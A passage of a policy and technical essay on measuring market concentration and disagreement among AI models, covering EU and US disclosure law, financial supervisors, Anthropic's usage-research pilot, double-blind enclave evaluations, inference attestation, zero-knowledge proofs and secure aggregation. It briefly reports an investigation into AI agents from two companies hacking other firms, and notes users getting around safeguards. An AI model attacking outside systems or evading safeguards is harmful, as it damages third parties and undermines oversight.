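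All these tests need a reference to compare with. A customer who buys Claude from a reseller can use Anthropic's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8 per cent of the time through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A disagreement study that used such a service could have compared the wrong models.

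Nobody outside Anthropic can check Anthropic's own API in this way. Outsiders can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't prove that the earlier answers came from the advertised model.

A detected change also may not matter. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, which might change fewer than one in a thousand hiring recommendations. The cheap tests are therefore most useful for telling researchers when to repeat the full disagreement test, which shows whether the rate has changed.

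### Models used only inside companies

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a model that a company keeps for itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used inside AI companies first, and that some would never be released.

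Testing the public version of a model is a poor substitute for testing the internal one, even when both share the same parameters. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions read private code or start training runs. If the public version refused a question that the internal version answered, the two would count as disagreeing.

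Internal use can be substantial. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. No public estimate of market share includes this internal use. If a provider handles 50 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens the public uses each month, and its own staff use another 20 trillion, its share is 50 per cent of public use but 58 per cent of the total.

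This omission is harmless for many rules. A limit on hiring software, for example, can ignore the models AI companies use internally, because job applicants are affected by the models employers use. The omission matters more for claims about how AI develops, because companies use internal models to help build the next public ones. An error in an internal model could pass to its successors, and no outsider can test whether two companies' internal models share the error by asking both the same questions.

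Claims about frontier models as a whole are therefore much weaker than claims about the versions that researchers have tested. If models that outsiders can't query account for a fraction h of all use, which only the companies could supply, two random uses both involve testable models with probability (1 − h)². If Q is the figure for the testable models, the figure for all use lies between (1 − h)²Q and (1 − h)²Q + 1 − (1 − h)². In the earlier market that passed with a Q of 0.198, an h of only 10 per cent would widen the result to between 0.16 and 0.35, a range that includes the legal minimum.

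## What the law makes providers measure and disclose

Governments can force companies to hand over figures that outsiders can't obtain, including figures on models they use only internally. But so far, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require any provider to report its market share or how often its model disagrees with a rival's. The table lists the closest requirements in these laws and in the rules for banks.

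| Law | Relevant information | Who receives it | Could it yield market shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute; numbers of business and end users, if the European Commission considers them | The Commission | Yes, for the EU, if the Commission demanded counts from every provider |
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users of online platforms and search engines in the EU | The public | Only roughly, and only for the services it covers |
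| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents | The public and a state emergency office | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and the state's financial regulator | No |
| EU and UK rules for financial firms | Which technology suppliers each firm depends on | Financial supervisors | Yes, by number of financial firms |

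A regulator can measure disagreement between models by opening an account with each provider and asking questions, as anyone else can. Legal powers matter more for measuring the models' deployment shares.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), under Article 51 of the consolidated text that the European Commission published in July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

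Two of those criteria concern use. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The other is the model's reach in the EU market, which counts as high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

A threshold of 10,000 business users is much too low to indicate a dominant model. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is less than 0.04 per cent of them. The threshold is also the same however many business users a provider's rivals have. And it doesn't account for how much each business uses the model. A bank that makes a million lending decisions with it counts the same as a business that opened an account but doesn't use it.

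The Commission could get better figures by requesting them from providers. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, which includes a model's size and training compute, and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. A provider might object that no duty in the Act concerns its market share. The Commission's best reply is probably that the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach, and that a provider can't assess such a risk properly without knowing how much people use the model. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could send every large provider the same request and use the answers to calculate each one's share of use in the EU.

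*Article 92* goes further and lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for these evaluations, up to everything the provider's own employees can access. With access to the hosting infrastructure, evaluators could see which version of a model answers ordinary customers, which no test available to outsiders can establish.

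The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would keep the provider from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them.

Each evaluation is limited to a particular model, so comparing five providers' internal systems would take five decisions. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must also consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the people who know most about evaluating these models often have such contracts.

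Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Signatories with the most advanced models send the AI Office a report on each model, describing how people have used it and are expected to use it, and which versions are on the market. These reports would help researchers find out which version to test if the AI Office published them. But a description of use doesn't show how much people use a model, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

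From December 2, 2027, the Act will also require public bodies, lenders and some insurers that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's rights and to state how often they intend to use the system and who is likely to be affected. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they will have to send the results to a national authority, using a template that the Commission is now drafting. These assessments could provide an estimate of how many decisions AI affects, which no provider has. But the Act doesn't require them to name the general-purpose model behind the system, and most private employers don't have to file an assessment. Adding a line to the template for the model and its version would make the assessments much more useful for measuring concentration in lending.

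### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

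Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company could answer the monitoring question fully by describing its methods, without revealing how many people use its models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

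In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many such incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

The Commission doesn't appear to have asked anyone for usage totals, but it now has a reason to, since it needs them to compare the two companies' incident counts.

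### Published user numbers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the only one of these laws that requires companies to publish a usage figure. Every six months, online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. Those with at least 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, take on extra duties once the Commission designates them.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), more than a third of the population. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

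The figure of 159.1 million covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call them "only a slice" of its users in the EU, and say it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Nobody can calculate a market share from the figure either, because there is no market total to divide it by. Google publishes the number of people who use Google Search, but some of them never read its AI-written summaries, and a chatbot that didn't search the web would have no search users to report.

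Designation may help researchers more by giving them access to unpublished data. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, researchers vetted by the authorities can request such data to study systemic risks in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A vetted team could ask OpenAI which model versions answered searches about an election, and how many each answered. The team would have to show that this information bears on one of the risks the law lists, which include harm to elections and public health.

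Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. They could use it to test disagreement on the chat product that people use, instead of the API. But ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, so OpenAI could argue that the answers aren't publicly accessible.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act (DSA) deals well with several models failing in the same way. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, treat such failures as a separate level of risk, which can arise when institutions use models trained on similar data. They object that the AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models. Under that definition, if five less advanced hiring systems rejected the same qualified people, this wouldn't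 count as a systemic risk, however many employers used them. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better, but its duties concern the risks of one company's service at a time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unusually, the law also covers internal use. Large developers must summarize, for the same office, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries don't have to include how much the developers use these models.

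New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act gives providers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

Legislators could have chosen thresholds based on use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, listed the number of users as an alternative to computing power and advised choosing a threshold that fits the policy's goal. Computing power was a reasonable choice for a law about catastrophic risk, since a dangerous model could do great harm with few users, but that choice means California receives no information about concentration.

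Comparable federal duties for frontier developers were still proposals in November 2026. The Trump administration tried to limit the states' laws with a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.

### A threshold outsiders cannot check

Compute thresholds illustrate what happens when a rule depends on a number that only the provider knows. An outsider can estimate the computing power used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training on text, with a standard approximation:

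training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If an outsider wrongly guessed 400 billion parameters, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the model would seem to be covered in California as well. Closed providers rarely disclose parameter or token counts, and the approximation leaves out later training, which has become a larger part of the total.

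In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that such public estimates had typically been too high. It had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the statement that many models "used considerably less" and links to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the totals include training after the first stage. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic said only "most" models fell below 10²⁶ operations, so the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

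If the statement is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell outside the definition of a frontier model in SB 53. Anthropic published safety reports anyway, but California's law didn't require them for these models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have established this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Such a forecast depends on how much computing power developers use for each model, and outsiders had evidently been misjudging that amount for at least one leading developer.

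Regulators aren't in a much better position if they can't check what providers tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute. The powers in Article 92 should be enough for this, but the AI Office would need staff who can interpret training logs.

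Even a verified compute figure may not measure what legislators care about. If developers can reach the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set there misses some of the models legislators meant to cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended such thresholds as a first filter but advised regulators to update them and add other metrics as the technology changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect such changes.

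A limit on market share would be harder still to check, since each company's share depends on its competitors' records too.

### What financial supervisors collect

Financial supervisors have come closest to monitoring concentration in AI, mostly by collecting information from customers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors collect. In November 2025 the European supervisors used these registers to name 19 suppliers as critical. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

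This method avoids the providers' objections because no provider has to disclose anything. It also covers the use of AI inside other companies' products, which surveys of the public miss. However, it measures share by number of firms and may attribute use to the wrong supplier. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its register may list Amazon as the supplier and Anthropic further down the chain or not at all.

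In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most-named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 per cent of all the model suppliers that firms named. That figure is consistent with a concentration measure C, the sum of squared shares, anywhere from 0.06, if the three had equal shares and all the others were tiny, to 0.19, if one of the three had nearly the whole 44 per cent. The survey is also old for this market, and *The AI Resilience Gap* notes that foundation models made up only about a sixth of the uses that firms reported.

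The UK's regime for critical third parties would allow supervisors to act on such figures. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, after considering how important its services are and how many firms rely on them. The supplier must then meet resilience rules set jointly by the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators. As of July 2026, commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

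The Financial Stability Board, an international body that includes central banks and finance ministries, published indicators in October 2025 that national authorities could use to monitor AI adoption and dependence on outside suppliers. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, held back by missing data and inconsistent definitions. National figures can't be meaningfully added together if, for example, one country counts spam filters as AI and another counts only language models.

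None of this measures whether the suppliers' models make the same mistakes. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that resilience rules are designed to detect services that stop working, whereas an AI model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Its example is a lender whose model becomes less accurate as a new kind of customer starts applying. Every monitor shows the service is available, so the lender records no breach. Supervisors would have to test several lenders' models on the same applications to catch them failing in this way.

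### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government would be able to block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. By December 1, OpenAI was also calling for limits, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

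David Sacks, the Trump adviser who suspects AI companies of using safety rules against open models, also called this plan "regulatory capture." The objection has some merit, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for resident evaluators and withstand a two-month wait more easily than a small rival can. It would be weaker if the law had a revenue threshold like California's, which would exempt small companies.

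A more practical difficulty is choosing a measure that would trigger the rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is low when a model predicts text well:

loss = −(average log-probability that the model gives to each correct next token)

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but described several drawbacks. The measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone wouldn't restrict progress from that stage. Outsiders also couldn't check the figure, because they would need log-probabilities from the model before this later training, and the leading closed providers don't offer customers that version.

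The companies have also proposed measures of their internal activity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want every leading company to publish how it allocates its computing power, measured in GPU-hours, or hours of work by the chips that run AI models. In their example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and uses 51 per cent to serve customers.

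The GPU-hours used to serve customers would be a poor measure of market share, because some models need more computing per request than others. Suppose company X uses a million GPU-hours a month to serve customers and company Y uses 500,000. X has two thirds of the total, but if its model needs four times as much computing per request as Y's, X answers only a third of the requests.

The log behind the published figure would be more useful than the figure itself, because Dean and Larsen propose that companies record the model and the type of work for each entry. If a law required this log in order to slow AI development, it would also create most of the records needed to calculate shares. Amodei's plan doesn't include usage figures, but adding them would be a small burden on companies compared with the rest of the plan.

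### Who should see the figures

Most of these laws protect the companies' secrets. The Commission generally can't disclose business secrets it obtains in proceedings under the AI Act, and SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

Confidential disclosure may be enough to enforce a limit, especially if the regulator can inspect the records behind the numbers and fine a company that lies. The AI Office has also set up a whistleblower channel where employees can report figures they know are false. Publication alone provides none of these checks. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million search users is public, for example, but readers cannot verify it.

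Secrecy does more damage when people are trying to judge whether the limit is in the right place. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had been in force for 11 months before Anthropic voluntarily published the fact that most of its new models were below it. If Anthropic had told only a regulator, legislators in other states might have kept copying the threshold.

Confidential access also leaves the public dependent on the judgement of whoever has it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing. But they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions,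 and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Market shares don't raise this problem to the same degree, because a count of requests needs little interpretation and wouldn't teach a rival how to build a model. The regulator would still have to be careful about which totals it published together. In the earlier example, companies A, B and C have 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the market, which gives a concentration measure of 0.445. If the regulator published that figure along with the market's total of 100 million requests a month, A could work out its rivals' shares. A knows that it answered 60 million requests, so the other two shares must add up to 0.40 and their squares to 0.085, and only 0.25 and 0.15 fit. Many combinations would fit in a market with a dozen providers, but in a market with three, the regulator should publish such figures late or announce only whether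 the market met the limit.

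## How measurement could be done inside providers' systems

Outsiders can measure a closed model without transcripts or parameters leaving its provider. They write a question or a test, software runs it on machines that hold the data, and only the results leave, after someone has checked them for secrets. In 2026, Anthropic tried one version of this by letting outside researchers study how people use Claude, and Google tried another by letting outside evaluators test a Gemini model without showing Google their questions. Neither trial measured market shares or disagreement between models, but a system for measuring them could reuse parts of both.

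### Anthropic's pilot

In the spring of 2026, three groups designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code. Each group drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

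The researchers never saw a conversation. They used Anthropic Insights, a tool that the company introduced in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) and renamed in August 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how a question becomes a result:

1. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for.
2. Claude reads every conversation in the sample and answers the question for each one.
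3. If the question is multiple-choice, software counts the answers. If it is open-ended, software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. The software drops or merges groups that contain too few users or conversations.
5. Anthropic's staff read every remaining description, looking for private details and poor quality.
6. The researchers receive the descriptions and counts, with tables showing how the answers to one question relate to the answers to another.

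Before the real run, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the transcripts. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final questions. The groups had about 60 days to analyse what they received.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found. In each study, Anthropic edited or removed 1.8 to 3.3 per cent of the groups, covering 3 to 4.3 per cent of conversations, because they described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why in each case. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording had made them misleading.

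These are generous terms, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and its own team made the final decision about what to share. A permanent programme would need a way to admit researchers the company doesn't know, including its critics.

The pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, whose traffic matters most for rules about hiring or lending, so it can't show how employers' screening software uses Claude. METR's sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. All three groups received counts from a sample without the total number of conversations it came from, so nobody can calculate a market share from the results.

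### What the Stanford group found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 56 per cent involved work that was hard to undo, affected outsiders or had serious consequences if it went wrong. People led the work in 72 per cent of conversations, with Claude assisting. Anthropic's summary puts consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations, but 34 per cent of the sample contained no task, so the share of all conversations is about 37 per cent.

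The most useful parts of the study for measuring disagreement are its sorting of people's requests into 185 groups and its data on which version of Claude handled each conversation. With a similar breakdown from each provider, researchers could weight a disagreement test by what people ask and choose the versions that people use. Sampling error would hardly matter. If a tenth of conversations concern one subject, a random sample of 250,000 gives that share to within about 0.1 percentage points.

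### Errors that nobody could check

Misclassification is a bigger problem than sampling error. A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff reword questions over several weeks to address this. The outside groups couldn't do the same, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review after each change.

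Shao and colleagues checked each question on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers matched theirs only 56 per cent of the time at first, so they reworded the questions until the answers matched on all ten. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 tries, and the team had adjusted the wording to fit the same conversations. WildChat's users are also more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories in the real run.

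Anthropic's guidance to the researchers describes other weaknesses in the tool. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. It also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3 per cent of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group, but the test covered only questions about a conversation's topic. A disagreement test needs that kind of question, so it would rely on a better-tested part of the tool than estimates of how often Claude causes harm would.

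Researchers could measure the tool's errors by adding invented conversations, whose correct categories they know, to the sample. If the tool misclassified 8 per cent of them, the researchers could correct their results without reading any user's words. The invented conversations would have to resemble real ones. This is difficult for researchers who have never seen any, so the provider would have to help write them.

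Anthropic also supplied $1,000 of Claude credits for a privacy check, in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

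The audit is good evidence that this release was safe, but weaker evidence that a release including business data would be. Anthropic thought the same flaw was unlikely to expose a company's private software, partly because the pilot had excluded business customers. Including them would make the results more useful to regulators but would also bring back the risk of exposing such software.

Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February, and by August only Stanford had finished its write-up. The company is asking researchers to register their interest but hasn't decided how far to expand the pilot. But routine measurement should take less time and fewer resources than original research, because a regulator could settle the wording once and ask the same questions every quarter.

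### Testing a model in a secure enclave

Insights protects users from researchers, but the provider sees everything the researchers ask. If evaluators use secret test questions, the provider could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside testing do particularly little to protect evaluators.

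A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer that keeps data secret even from the people who operate the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the key that the chip derives from them.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
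3. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list. This signed list is called an attestation.
4. The provider and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of software they have agreed to trust.
5. The provider sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

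Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters and Google couldn't see the questions or answers. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinated the test. Its 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data.

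Google's test offered less protection than the method allows. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators also could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model. AVERI knew this and accepted it. An evaluator with more reason to distrust Google could ask to use a different cloud company.

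*Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests including public code for running the model in the software that everyone can inspect, so that only the parameters stay secret. Google would have had to rewrite parts of its software to do this, which the project's engineers judged too much work.

Another limit is that the test ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many connected machines. Encryption adds less than 5 per cent to computing time, so speed isn't much of an obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

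Enclaves could measure how much models disagree on private questions, which ordinary API access can't do. Suppose a hospital has 2,400 real questions from patients and may not show them to any AI company. Two providers could load their models into one enclave, the hospital could load the questions, and the enclave could release only the disagreement rate, such as 7 per cent. Neither provider would see the questions or the other's model. Nobody appears to have done this with two companies' models. It would require three parties to agree, and agreement between two was already hard in Google's test.

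### Attesting the model that customers use

An enclave can establish which model was tested, but the provider may serve customers a different one. Checking this would require the machines that serve customers to produce attestations as well. A customer or auditor could then compare the fingerprint of the model that answered with that of the model researchers tested.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates how close this and 19 other ways of governing deployed models are to practical use. Fifteen of the 20 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. Counting the tokens in each request is one of them. The strongest methods of checking a provider's claims are further off:

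| Method | Ansari's estimate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | 2 to 3 years | Cloud companies sell enclaves, but none of the four AI services studied offers attested answers through its API |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | 5 to 10 years | Research designs exist, but no commercial service |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each answer | 5 to 10 years | Producing the proofs takes too much computing |

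Providers could supply usage counts now, but outsiders would mostly have to trust that the counts were accurate. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater examined seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five, and was more pessimistic about the other two.

Anthropic is working on part of the first method. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for protecting customers' data by showing that it is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Similar proofs, called attestations, could identify the model. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the chip makers and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Leaving out those chips would be a serious gap in any scheme meant to cover every provider.

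### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. After answering a request, it computes a proof that the committed parameters produce that answer from that request. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust a chip maker, and a provider that used different parameters has practically no chance of passing.

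Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November, after Ansari's ratings. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which rules out proving every answer a popular chatbot gives.

An audit needs far fewer proofs. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. It processes text in pieces of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the next token after the piece. If a researcher sent the model 2,400 job applications of that length and asked for a one-token recommendation on each, a single chip could prove all the recommendations in about six hours.

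However, the proofs would cover a slightly different model from the one companies usually run. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can vary with the hardware, while FlashProve converts the model to whole numbers. On two sets of text, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of the time. In Sable, Solberg's own system, it differed 13.7 per cent of the time for one model. The conversion probably changes a hiring recommendation less often than the next word of an encyclopedia article, but when a rule requires two models to disagree on 5 per cent of applications, researchers would have to check how much the conversion changes the result. A provider could avoid the issue by serving the converted model to everyone, with some loss of quality.

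Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, which is a drawback for closed models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak such a model's parameters.

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is designed for models that companies already serve. It checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation and allows for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. The proof also doesn't cover text from other models, such as a separate safety filter, so it can't guarantee that users received the tested model's answer unaltered.

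Providers could also commit to every answer and prove only a few. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which committing to a record of the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for Llama-2-7B. An auditor could later choose 300 answers at random and demand evidence for each. If the provider had used the wrong model for 1 per cent of requests, and each check was reliable, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The provider would have to make its commitments before learning which answers the auditor would choose, so it couldn't use the right model only for those. But the evidence includes some of the model's parameters, so a closed provider would want to show it only to the auditor.

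### Adding up counts that stay secret

Attestations and proofs are used to verify which model answered. Calculating market shares also requires combining usage counts that providers don't want their rivals to see. In secure aggregation, each provider disguises its count with random numbers that cancel out when a regulator adds the counts together.

Suppose providers A, B and C answered 60, 25 and 15 million requests last month. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 999. A and B choose 412, A and C choose 735, and B and C choose 540. In each pair, the first provider adds the number to its count in millions and the second subtracts it. If a provider's result is negative, it adds thousands until it is not. Each provider then divides its result by 1,000 and keeps only the remainder.

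| Provider | True count (millions) | Calculation | Number sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 + 412 + 735 = 1,207 | 207 |
| B | 25 | 25 − 412 + 540 = 153 | 153 |
| C | 15 | 15 − 735 − 540 = −1,260 | 740 |

The regulator adds 207, 153 and 740 to get 1,100, then divides by 1,000 and takes the remainder, 100, which is the true total in millions. The number 207 alone reveals nothing about A's count, because with different random numbers A could have sent anything from 0 to 999. If the regulator publishes the total, A learns that its share is 60 per cent and that its rivals together answered 40 million requests, but not how many each rival answered.

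The method has practical weaknesses. If A and B share their counts with each other, they can work out C's by subtraction. If C drops out, the regulator is left with 207 + 153 = 360, which is meaningless. A and B can repair the total by disclosing the numbers they shared with C, but if C's submission then arrives late, the regulator can use those numbers to work out C's count. Masking also hides false reports, so if C falsely claims 30 million requests, the total becomes 115 million and nobody can tell why.

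### From a total to concentration and Q

The total isn't enough to calculate concentration, which depends on each provider's share. The providers could run a second round in which each submits the square of its count, using larger random numbers. The squares of 60, 25 and 15 add up to 4,450, and dividing that by the square of the total, 100, gives a concentration of 0.445. In a market of three, the regulator still couldn't publish both the total and the concentration without letting A work out its rivals' counts.

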